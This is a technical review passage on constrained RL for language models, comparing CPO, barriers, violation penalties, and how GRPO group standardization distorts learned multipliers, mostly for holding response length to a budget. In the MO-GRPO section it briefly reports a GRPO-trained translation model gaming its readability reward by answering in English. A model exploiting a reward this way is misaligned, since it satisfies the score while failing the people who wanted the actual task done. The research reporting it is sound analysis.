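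The experiment also differs from the theory. Li and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for a method that makes predictions for both the policy and the multiplier, but in the 7-billion-parameter run only the multiplier's update was optimistic. The KL term may have compensated for the missing policy prediction, since in the recurrence an optimistic multiplier needs a KL pull of only about 0.011 to settle, compared with 0.1 for a plain one. For neural networks, the proof guarantees only that training ends up near the optimum. That still goes further than *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, which leaves neural-network policies to future work.

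Li and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive. That suits a limit on harmfulness, but their update would have to change to hold length at a target.

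## Constraint methods without an adaptive multiplier

A learned multiplier can oscillate because it adds up past errors. Several methods from safe reinforcement learning don't do this. Their designers mostly wanted to keep simulated robots below a limit on unsafe behavior, so the methods may or may not be able to hold a language model's attribute at a target, which requires correcting errors in both directions.

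### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) solves a small constrained problem at every training step. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented it as the first general method for neural-network policies that nearly satisfies the constraint after each update. Primal-dual training promises this only once it has converged. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO looks for the policy that solves

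$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

Here $A$ is the advantage for the reward and $A_C$ is the advantage for the cost. The left side of the first constraint predicts the new policy's cost from data that the old policy, $\pi_k$, produced. This prediction is reliable only for policies close to $\pi_k$, so the second constraint keeps the new policy inside a "trust region" of size $\delta$. The KL divergence in the second constraint is between the new policy and $\pi_k$, not the reference policy.

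For small steps, CPO replaces the problem with a simpler one. Let $g$ and $b$ be the gradients of the reward and the cost, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, and $e=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ the current error. The change in parameters, $x$, then solves

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12 x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

and when the constraints are compatible, the solution is

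$$x=\frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g-m\,b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $m\ge 0$ are the multipliers of the two constraints. The number $m$ plays the same role as a learned multiplier, but CPO calculates it from scratch at each update.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

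A line search follows both kinds of step and shortens them if the sampled estimates still break a constraint.

In the 200-token example, shifting the mean length by $y$ tokens adds a KL divergence of $y^2/5000$. If $\delta$ is 0.01 per response, one update can move the mean by at most 7.1 tokens. When answers average 205 tokens, bringing the mean down to 200 uses half of the allowed divergence, and CPO can use the other half to raise the reward in ways that don't affect length. When they average 215 tokens, one update can't bring the mean down to 200, so a recovery step brings it down to about 208.

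A developer could hold a target from both sides by letting $m$ be negative and having the recovery step follow the sign of the error. This is mathematically simple, but noise is more of a problem because CPO tries to correct the whole measured error in one step. A measurement error of 6 tokens, which is plausible for a batch of 512 responses, would by itself use up 72% of the KL budget.

CPO's guarantee also allows potentially large constraint violations. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost exceeds the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute expected cost advantage in any state. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. For undiscounted costs such as length, the bound as stated is infinite.

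Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the constraint cost almost directly to its limit, while a learned multiplier with a constant step size often corrected too much or too little. In one task, the multiplier kept a four-legged robot near the limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350. The cost then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Fixed penalties did worse on this task. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred very high constraint costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

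### What CPO would cost for a language model

The policies in these experiments were small. The one for a simulated humanoid had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and about 9,000 parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

CPO avoids building this matrix by computing $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of $H$ with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient, or more. If each of the two calculations takes ten iterations, an update needs 20 products before the line search starts. The method also stores several working vectors as large as the model, each taking 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A large cluster can handle this, but the extra computation and memory are hard to justify when a learned multiplier only requires updating a single number.

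The multiplier $m$ is much cheaper to estimate than the rest of the update. For a policy that is on target and can represent any distribution, the equations above reduce to

$$m=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

where the covariance and variance compare responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and $r$ includes any KL penalty. This is the slope from a regression of reward on length, and in the 200-token example it is 0.002, the correct multiplier. GRPO already samples several responses per prompt, so a developer could calculate the slope from each batch. It would only be approximate, since a neural network can't change its answers to each prompt independently, and small misses would accumulate unless something corrected them.

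CPO remains a starting point for research. For example, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the same local problem.

### Projection and Lyapunov methods

Projection methods split CPO's update in two. They first improve the reward inside the trust region without regard to the constraint, and then move to the closest policy that satisfies it. This removes the need for a line search and makes it easier to recover from violations. For one limit, the second stage changes the proposed step $x$ to

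$$x-\frac{\max(0,\;e+b^{\top}x)}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}\,H^{-1}b$$

Without the maximum, the formula corrects errors in both directions. If "closest" means the ordinary distance between parameters instead of KL divergence, $H$ drops out, and the second stage needs only the gradient of the average length, which would be practical to compute for a language model. But two parameter changes of the same size can affect the text very differently, so the projection might change the rest of the answer more than necessary.

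Lyapunov methods replace the constraint on a whole episode with one at every state. They construct a function that bounds the cost still to come, and allow only policies for which the next step's cost plus the expected bound afterwards does not exceed the current bound. For length, the function would have to estimate at each token how much longer the answer may run. This would require a second network like PPO's value function, which GRPO was designed to avoid. The bound also limits the cost only from above, so holding a target would require another bound from below. This seems excessive for an attribute that a program can measure once, when the answer is finished.

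### How CPO did on Safety Gym

CPO lost its advantage over learned multipliers in a harder test. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym and compared the methods on 18 of its tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The table gives scores relative to unconstrained PPO. "Violation" is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and TRPO is the unconstrained trust-region algorithm that CPO extends.

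| Method | Return, all tasks | Violation, all tasks | Return, four-legged robot | Violation, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with learned multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO with learned multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

CPO earned more reward than the learned multipliers but mostly failed to enforce the limit, and with the four-legged robot it violated the limit slightly more than PPO did with no constraint. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any that keeps it, so by their standard the learned multipliers performed better. They attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and note that the result contradicts the earlier paper, which shares an author with theirs.

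CPO's lack of memory probably contributes. Suppose that after every update, answers come out 5 tokens longer than the linear approximation predicts. CPO would target 200 tokens and get 205 every time. A learned multiplier sums past errors, so it would keep rising until the error disappeared, although the same summing also causes oscillation.

The comparison is limited because Ray and colleagues ran three random seeds per task and tuned the settings by hand. They also left out a learned predictor of unsafe states that Achiam and colleagues had used to tighten CPO's constraint, although CPO came close to its limits without the predictor in the original experiments. The learned multipliers' success with the four-legged robot means little, because the robot earned almost no reward. The violation score ignores costs below the limit, so it can't show which method would stay closest to a target.

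Newer benchmarks cover a wider range of methods but give no reason to prefer CPO for language models. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym, and OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* covers CPO, first-order methods such as FOCOPS, and Stooke and colleagues' PID controllers.

### Log barriers

A barrier method adds a term to the objective that becomes very negative as the policy approaches the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)+\mu\log\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)$$

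Interior-point policy optimization, proposed in 2019, adds such a term to PPO's objective. The derivative of the barrier shows that it acts like a multiplier of

$$m=\frac{\mu}{d-J_C(\pi)}$$

The penalty therefore depends only on how far the mean is below the limit. With a limit of 200 tokens in the running example, the mean settles at 191.5 tokens for $\mu=0.02$ and at 199 for $\mu=0.002$. A smaller $\mu$ brings the mean closer to the limit but makes the barrier steeper, which can destabilize training, so practitioners usually start with a large $\mu$ and shrink it.

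The logarithm is undefined at or above the limit, so training has to start strictly below it. This rules out the most natural limit for a nuisance attribute, the reference policy's own average (here 200 tokens), because training starts at that average. Even when training starts below the limit, noise can push a batch average above it while the true average is still below.

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, apply barriers to language models and avoid this problem with a relaxed version. If $z$ is the constraint error, which is negative when the policy satisfies the constraint, the quantity to add to the loss is

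$$B(z)=\begin{cases}-\mu\log(-z) & \text{if } z\le-\mu^2\\[2pt] z/\mu+\mu-\mu\log\mu^2 & \text{if } z>-\mu^2\end{cases}$$

The curve continues as a straight line close to the limit, so the method also works for a policy that starts out violating the constraint. The method smooths the measured error with a moving average and lowers $\mu$ during training. It takes only one optimization step at each value of $\mu$, and the paper acknowledges that theory does not guarantee convergence in this setting.

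In their length experiments, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructional conversations while keeping the average response length within a band. Without a constraint, responses averaged 121.6 tokens. All ten constrained models ended inside their bands. For the four narrowest bands, each 12.5 tokens wide, responses averaged 82.9, 92.7, 104.8 and 117.3 tokens, each within 1.7 tokens of the middle of its band. Task loss barely changed, ranging from 0.804 to 0.811 with a constraint, compared with 0.805 without one.

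This is good evidence that a barrier can control average length from above and below. It doesn't show whether a barrier would also work during reward maximization, because the main objective was to predict the text of example answers, and no reward model created pressure toward ever longer responses.

Such a push would matter. The two barriers of a band oppose each other, and their effects cancel in the middle:

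$$m=\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{1}{d_{\mathrm{hi}}-J_C}-\frac{1}{J_C-d_{\mathrm{lo}}}\right)$$

As $\mu$ shrinks, the mean length drifts toward the edge of the band where the reward is higher. In the running example, with a band from 195 to 205 tokens, the mean is about 203 at $\mu=0.01$ and 204.7 at $\mu=0.001$. A developer who wants the mean near the middle can use a narrow band or stop shrinking $\mu$ early.

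An ordinary barrier cannot enforce an exact target. Written as two inequalities, a target of 200 tokens requires the mean to be at most 200 and at least 200, and no policy is strictly inside both. One logarithm is undefined at 201 tokens, the other at 199, and both at 200. The relaxed barrier is still defined, but its linear parts dominate. Outside a tiny flat region around the target, it becomes a penalty on the distance from the target, with a weight that approaches $1/(2\mu)$.

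Dhillon and colleagues also compared barriers with learned multipliers, requiring minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both methods met these minimums. The table gives the task loss for the three pairs of minimums they tried with both methods.

| Minimum helpfulness | Minimum harmlessness | Learned multiplier | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
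| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

The barrier did slightly better each time. The models with learned multipliers exceeded the minimums by more than necessary, and Dhillon and colleagues found these multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate. The differences are small, and damping might have reduced the excess, so the results favor barriers over basic multiplier updates but not necessarily over more refined ones.

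### Penalizing only violations

Another option is a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains a 7-billion-parameter model to maximize

$$J_R(\pi)-w\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

with $w=20$ and a KL penalty. Unlike Peng and colleagues' method, it applies the maximum to the batch average and not to each response, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones.

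The idea comes from exact-penalty theory. In the running example, each extra token adds 0.002 to the reward. If $w$ is 0.001, the penalty is too weak and answers average 225 tokens. With any $w$ above 0.002, the best mean is exactly 200, because above 200 tokens the penalty outweighs the reward for length, and below 200 there is no penalty, so the reward favors longer answers. The developer therefore only needs a weight that is large enough. With an ordinary fixed penalty, the developer has to find the right weight, and a weight of 0.003 would shorten answers to 175 tokens.

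*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that this is better than learning a multiplier, because primal-dual theory guarantees feasibility only on average over the training run. The objection applies to plain updates, but less to the optimistic updates Li and colleagues studied.

Whether a weight is large enough depends on the correct multiplier, which the developer doesn't know. The paper proves that the violation is at most $\epsilon$ if $w\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. This assumes that the average reward is not negative; if it can be, the weight must be twice as large. For a reward between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of one token, the bound gives a weight of 1, 500 times what the running example needs.

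With a weight of $w=30$, every response in the paper's experiments was safe, but helpfulness dropped significantly, even though excess weight does no harm in theory. The paper uses $w=20$, chosen by trial, and acknowledges that the right value depends on the task.

Noise can explain at least part of this. Near the limit, the batch average falls on either side by chance, so the penalty sometimes switches on when the true average is within the limit. If the standard error is 6 tokens, the mean in the running example settles about 7 tokens below the limit with $w=0.02$ and 13 tokens below with $w=0.2$. A larger weight pushes the policy further below the limit, where noise triggers the penalty less often.

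The paper also replaced the model that scores harmfulness, and its ablation separates the effects of the two changes. Human evaluators judged responses to the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a set of requests for harmful content.

| Harmfulness scorer | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Penalty on violations | 67.5% | 62.5% |
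| New | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Penalty on violations | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The new objective raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 points with the old scorer and 20.5 points with the new one, but much of this gain may come from its larger penalty weight of 20. In a separate test with an adjustable weight between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. It is also unclear when the penalty was active. The paper lists limits of −0.4 and −0.5, but its harmfulness scores run from 0 to 1. Every batch would violate the limits as written, which would make the method an ordinary fixed penalty. More likely, the code reverses the sign.

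For a nuisance attribute, the natural version penalizes distance from the target in either direction:

$$J(\pi)-w\,\big|J_C(\pi)-d\big|$$

This two-sided penalty holds the mean at the target whenever its weight $w$ exceeds the size of the correct multiplier, whatever the multiplier's sign. Noise also shifts the mean less than it does with a one-sided limit, because mistaken pushes in the two directions nearly cancel. With the same standard error of 6 tokens, the mean in the running example settles less than one token above 200 at $w=0.02$. But at that weight, each update pushes length up or down ten times as hard as necessary, which adds noise to training. The weight must also be large enough for the whole run. If the reward per extra token rose to 0.03, a weight of 0.02 would let answers grow to 450 tokens.

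## How group standardization distorts the multiplier

A multiplier can hold an attribute at its target only if raising the multiplier reliably increases the pressure on that attribute. GRPO makes this less reliable because it standardizes each response's combined score, $s=r-mc$, within the group, and the standard deviation it divides by depends on the multiplier $m$. A larger multiplier therefore increases both the penalty and the number that divides it. Girgis and colleagues analyze this effect and propose standardizing the reward $r$ and the cost $c$ separately before weighting them.

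### Effective weights

Let $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the combined score within a group, and let $Z_r$ and $Z_c$ be the standardized reward and cost. The advantage is then

$$A=\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_s}\,Z_r-\frac{m\,\sigma_c}{\sigma_s}\,Z_c,\qquad \sigma_s=\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+m^2\sigma_c^2-2m\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}$$

The two fractions are the effective weights of the reward and the cost. For example, in a group of four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 and costs 1, 0, 1, 0, the rewards and costs are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.5.

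| Reward | Cost | Advantage at $m=1$ | Advantage at $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.41 | −1.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

At a multiplier of 1, the reward and the cost each have an effective weight of 0.707. At a multiplier of 3, the cost weight rises to only 0.949, while the reward weight falls to 0.316. Tripling the multiplier therefore increases the cost weight by about a third and cuts the reward weight by more than half. The squares of the two weights always add up to 1 in this group, so no multiplier can push the cost weight above 1.

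The feedback also gets weaker as the multiplier grows. Near zero, adding 0.01 to the multiplier adds 0.01 to the cost weight. At a multiplier of 3, the same change adds about 0.0003 to the cost weight and subtracts three times as much from the reward weight.

Girgis and colleagues' sensitivity theorem describes this for any group and any number of constraints. When a multiplier rises, the policy gradient puts more weight on the corresponding cost, as intended, but the new denominator also rescales the whole update, including the parts that come from the reward and the other constraints. The size of this rescaling depends on the covariance between that cost and the combined score. Girgis and colleagues also pass their multipliers through a softmax, so raising one lowers the rest. This happens with either way of standardizing.

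Within a single group, the denominator divides every term by the same number, so at $m=3$ the cost still counts three times as much as the reward, as the Lagrangian requires. They conclude that changing one multiplier alters the relative weights of the other terms, which is not quite right for a single group. The relative weights go wrong when training adds up many groups with different denominators.

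### When every answer is correct

The worst case is a group in which every answer is correct. What follows is a deduction from the formula, not one of Girgis and colleagues' results. If all rewards are equal, subtracting the mean removes them, and the combined score varies only through the cost. Its standard deviation is then $m\sigma_c$, and for any positive multiplier

$$A=\frac{-m\,(c-\bar c)}{m\,\sigma_c}=-Z_c$$

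When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, their task rewards are equal, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the multiplier. A multiplier of 0.0001 therefore pushes the cost down as strongly as a multiplier of 100. If four correct answers have lengths of 200, 200, 200 and 201 tokens, the longest gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a single wrong answer among four would get with no length penalty.

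Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for a fixed length penalty and note that it is only approximate, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator. In their GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, making the coefficient 2.5 times as large changed the reduction in length by only 4.4% but lowered accuracy by 4.0%.

The cancellation is complete only in uniform groups, but it is almost complete in nearly uniform ones. The table gives the effective weight of length for groups of 16 answers, assuming lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens and are unrelated to correctness.

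| Correct answers | $m=0.0002$ per token | $m=0.002$ per token | $m=0.02$ per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the multiplier of 0.002 from the earlier 200-token example, length counts five times as much on a prompt that the model always solves as on one it solves half the time. This may help if the aim is to save tokens, since easy questions probably need fewer. It is worse if length is a nuisance attribute, because answers to easy questions could get shorter while answers to hard ones get longer, with the overall average still on target.

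A two-sided target also allows a negative multiplier, which makes the uniform groups push length up at full strength. Their effect therefore reverses abruptly as the multiplier crosses zero. Suppose 30% of groups are uniform, and the correlation between reward and length is 0.2 in the rest. When the multiplier is near zero, the mixed groups push length up with a strength of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The uniform groups push it down with a strength of 0.3 if the multiplier is even slightly positive, and up with the same strength if it is slightly negative. Without a KL term, practically no multiplier balances the two, so the multiplier would have to keep switching sign, reversing a strong push on length each time. Targets set at the reference policy's own value are especially prone to this because their multipliers start at zero and may need to stay small.

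The same cancellation occurs in any method that standardizes the combined reward within groups. One example is *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a token-budget method built on GRPO. Its cost is zero within the budget, so the cancellation affects only groups with at least one overlong answer. As training raises accuracy, more groups become uniform, and the multiplier loses control over a growing share of the update.

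*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that when 15 of 16 answers are correct, a correct answer of above-average length may get a negative advantage. At a multiplier of 0.002, this happens to any correct answer more than 31 tokens longer than average. Subtracting the mean is enough to cause this, so changing the denominator would not prevent it.

### Standardizing before weighting

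Girgis and colleagues' remedy is to calculate

$$A=Z_r-m\,Z_c$$

They call this "scalarizing advantages" as opposed to "scalarizing rewards". In the group of four, raising the multiplier from 1 to 3 now triples the cost weight and leaves the reward weight at 1. (With their softmax, the weights go from 0.5 each to 0.75 for the cost and 0.25 for the reward.) In a group where every answer is correct, the cost pressure is again proportional to the multiplier, and it passes smoothly through zero if the multiplier changes sign.

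The update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. The multiplier is now a penalty per standard deviation instead of a penalty per token that is the same for every prompt. If the standard deviation of length is 10 tokens in one group and 100 in another, an extra token is penalized ten times as heavily in the first. The developer also can no longer tell from the multiplier's final value how much they would gain by relaxing the target.

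*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that two responses with the same total reward can get different advantages under separate standardization. For example, if the costs in the group of four become 1, 0, 0, 0 and the multiplier is 1, a correct answer with a cost of 1 and a wrong answer with no cost both have a combined score of 0. Standardizing the combined score gives both an advantage of −0.58. Standardizing reward and cost separately gives the correct answer −0.73 and the wrong one −0.42, because a violation counts for more when it is rare in its group.

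The estimates are also noisiest when violations are rare. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a group's standard deviation creates a minimum level of gradient noise, which rises as the group's variance shrinks. By its formula, this minimum is about four times as high for a group with one violation in 16 as for a group with eight in 16.

The method can still hold a target despite this, because the multiplier update uses the attribute's actual average and the multiplier settles only when that average is right. The reward may be lower, however, because the policy no longer finds the way to meet the target that loses the least reward.

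Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would follow the Lagrangian more closely, because the advantage would be simply $(r-\bar r)-m(c-\bar c)$. But Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in *GDPO*, when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of the model's outputs had the correct format, but none did when the division was left out. However, their correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and their format reward only from 0 to 1, and both had the same fixed weight. A learned multiplier on format would have kept rising until the format improved, so this result may not apply when the multiplier is learned.

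Other fixes keep the combined score. Chang and colleagues train only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. This avoids the cancellation, but then nothing directly controls length on the prompts the model always solves, where Wu and colleagues saw answers keep growing. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) sets a minimum value for the denominator. When the standard deviation falls below that minimum, the pressure is again proportional to the multiplier. The method also adds a constraint term after standardization, so the denominator cannot shrink it. It met a battery-charge target in 75.4% of cases, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a learned multiplier, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the minimum.

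### The same step with fixed weights

Two methods that predate Constrained GRPO also standardize each reward separately, but they don't learn the weights. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) adds the standardized rewards with equal weights. The paper proves that under ordinary GRPO, if the rewards are uncorrelated with each other, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training. Under MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.71.

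One test was English-to-Japanese translation, with rewards for accuracy and readability. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the GRPO-trained model got almost full marks for readability by answering in English. MO-GRPO scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. In comparisons judged by a separate model, MO-GRPO's translations beat the base model's 68.8% of the time, while GRPO's beat them only 35.6% of the time.

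GDPO allows unequal weights but keeps them fixed during training. It also standardizes the weighted sum across the whole batch, so reward and cost again share a denominator. Because this denominator is the same for every group, it preserves the ratio between reward and cost, but it would still limit how much a rising multiplier could increase the overall size of the advantages.

On mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 53.1% on the AIME competition, and 0.2% of its answers exceeded the limit. With GRPO, it scored 50.2%, and 2.1% of its answers exceeded the limit. The model had scored 55.4% before fine-tuning, so both methods lost some accuracy in shortening the answers.

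In GDPO, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. According to the paper, staying short is much easier than being correct, so the model maximizes the length reward at almost any weight. Standardizing each reward separately therefore does not make it easy to pick a weight in advance.

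*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts at standardizing each reward separately, all of which failed. It attributes the failure of the five-reward run to dilution. This is consistent with MO-GRPO's theory, in which five uncorrelated rewards at equal weight, including correctness, each have a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. One of the other runs ran out of memory, so the four failures are not equally informative. Learned multipliers could reduce the dilution by shrinking once their constraints are met.

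### Tests of Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two ways of standardizing in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. An agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava at most 1% of the time and running low on battery at most 1% of the time. With combined standardization, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With separate standardization, the rates rose toward the 1% limits, and results varied less across five random seeds. In a test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits under combined standardization.

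The cancellation probably explains much of this. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, so in many early groups no attempt receives any reward, and even a tiny weight on lava then has its full effect. For an attribute with a target, rates this far below the target would miss it.

Their language-model test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The objective was shorter answers and correctness was a constraint, so the test does not show whether the method can hold length at a target. The minimum for correctness was 75% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 90% for the 3B model and 95% for the 7B model. Two further constraints required the right format and a valid integer in 99% of answers. The table gives correctness on test problems and average answer length.

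| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4%, 347 tokens | 64.2%, 753 tokens | 89.1%, 328 tokens |
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 tokens | 77.0%, 330 tokens | 76.8%, 127 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO, combined | 64.0%, 247 tokens | 75.1%, 335 tokens | 73.1%, 120 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 71.2%, 293 tokens | 80.2%, 350 tokens | 88.7%, 257 tokens |

Separate standardization gave higher correctness than combined standardization at every size, by 7.2, 5.1 and 15.6 points. At 7B, PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than separate standardization, at 89.1%, but its answers were 28% longer. PPO does not standardize within groups, so it avoids this distortion.

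The large gap at 7B fits the formula. A strong model solves most grade-school problems on every attempt, so only length varies within those groups. Combined standardization then rewards brevity at full strength no matter how high the correctness multiplier rises, which would explain the 120-token answers. With separate standardization, a higher correctness multiplier lowers the weight on length in every group because the weights come from a softmax.

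No method reached its correctness minimum on the test problems. Separate standardization fell short by 3.8, 9.8 and 6.3 points. Girgis and colleagues report that training met all the thresholds on the training set, and they attribute the shortfall to a small shift between the training and test sets. That explanation is hard to believe for the combined version at 7B, which fell 22 points short.

On a driving benchmark, the vehicle stayed within the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes with separate standardization and 88.7% with combined standardization. Both fell short of the 99% target.

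These comparisons show that standardization matters when the multiplier is learned, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from learning the multiplier. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested that on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. It required the model's reasoning to agree with its final answer at least 95% of the time and set minimums for how accurately the reasoning described the image. The table gives accuracy and the share of answers that contradicted the reasoning.

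| Training | Accuracy | Contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, task reward only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Extra rewards, combined standardization | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Separate standardization, multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate standardization, learned multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Kancheti and colleagues call separate standardization the primary driver of the improvement. However, the run with combined standardization also used somewhat different rewards, so comparing it with the others does not isolate the effect of standardization. The two runs with separate standardization differ only in whether the multipliers were fixed or learned. Learning them raised accuracy by 0.8 points and allowed slightly more contradictions, as expected when a constraint is more than satisfied. A fixed weight of 1 already met the consistency requirement, but it could not adjust to trade the excess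 consistency for accuracy.

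## Response length held to a token budget

Researchers have most often tested learned multipliers in language models on response length. A program can count tokens exactly, and shorter answers cost less to generate. The savings are largest for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a mathematics problem. Nearly all of these experiments train against an answer checker and set the budget far below the model's usual length. They therefore test whether a multiplier can shorten answers to a limit, not whether it can keep them at their original length.

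### Why the linear cost made answers collapse

In *LACONIC*, Liu and colleagues maximize the task reward while limiting the average length to a budget of $B$ tokens. They limit the average, not each answer, because olympiad problems need more tokens than simple arithmetic. After a batch with average length $\bar L$, the multiplier becomes

$$m\leftarrow\min\Big(\Lambda,\;\max\big(0,\;m+\eta\,(\bar L/B-1)\big)\Big)$$

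where $\Lambda$ is a ceiling. Dividing by the budget turns the error into a fraction, so answers that are 10% too long raise the multiplier by $0.1\eta$ whatever the budget is.

The textbook Lagrangian subtracts $m(L-B)/B$ from the reward of a response with $L$ tokens. Liu and colleagues tried this linear penalty on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a budget of 550 tokens. Answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens, and training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. Length and accuracy later recovered, and the final model was about as good as one trained with the method they eventually adopted. On the reasoning model DeepScaleR-1.5B, answers also collapsed early in training. The final model averaged 3,281 tokens on test problems under a budget of 1,500, only slightly fewer than the 3,484 tokens with plain GRPO.

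They blame the linear cost, which rewards every token saved, even in answers already within the budget. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correct multiplier in the 200-token example also rewards every token saved, and there it only cancels the reward's incentive for length. Group standardization probably explains the rest, since any positive multiplier pushes length down at full strength in groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. As answers got shorter and accuracy fell, more groups became all wrong, so the reward for correctness did less to counter this pressure. The pressure stops only when the multiplier reaches zero. With answers close to zero tokens, the multiplier falls by $\eta$ per step, so at a step size of 0.002, which Liu and colleagues used in other runs, it takes 50 steps to fall from 0.1 to zero.

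Their remedy is a clipped cost:

$$c=\max\left(0,\;\frac{L-B}{B}\right)$$

Answers within the budget now receive no penalty, so the penalty gives no incentive to shorten them further. The multiplier update still uses the ordinary average length, in which short answers offset long ones.

This mismatch changes the distribution of lengths. In the 200-token example, a clipped cost with a limit of 200 brings the mean to 200 at a multiplier of 0.004 per excess token, twice the earlier value, because the penalty now acts on only half of the answers. The reward still lengthens the short answers while the penalty shortens the long ones, so the standard deviation falls from 50 to about 34 tokens. The linear cost would have left it unchanged. This narrowing is a drawback for a developer who wants length left alone, especially if the long answers belong to hard questions.

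### The ceiling and the guarantee

The ceiling on the multiplier keeps brevity from outweighing correctness. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A correct answer of length $L$ above the budget then scores $1-m(L-B)/B$, and a short wrong answer scores 0. For the correct answer to stay ahead at any length up to the cap $L_{\max}$, the multiplier must stay below

$$\Lambda=\frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}$$

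With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 4,000, the multiplier's ceiling is 1. At that ceiling, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.5, and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores the same as a short wrong answer.

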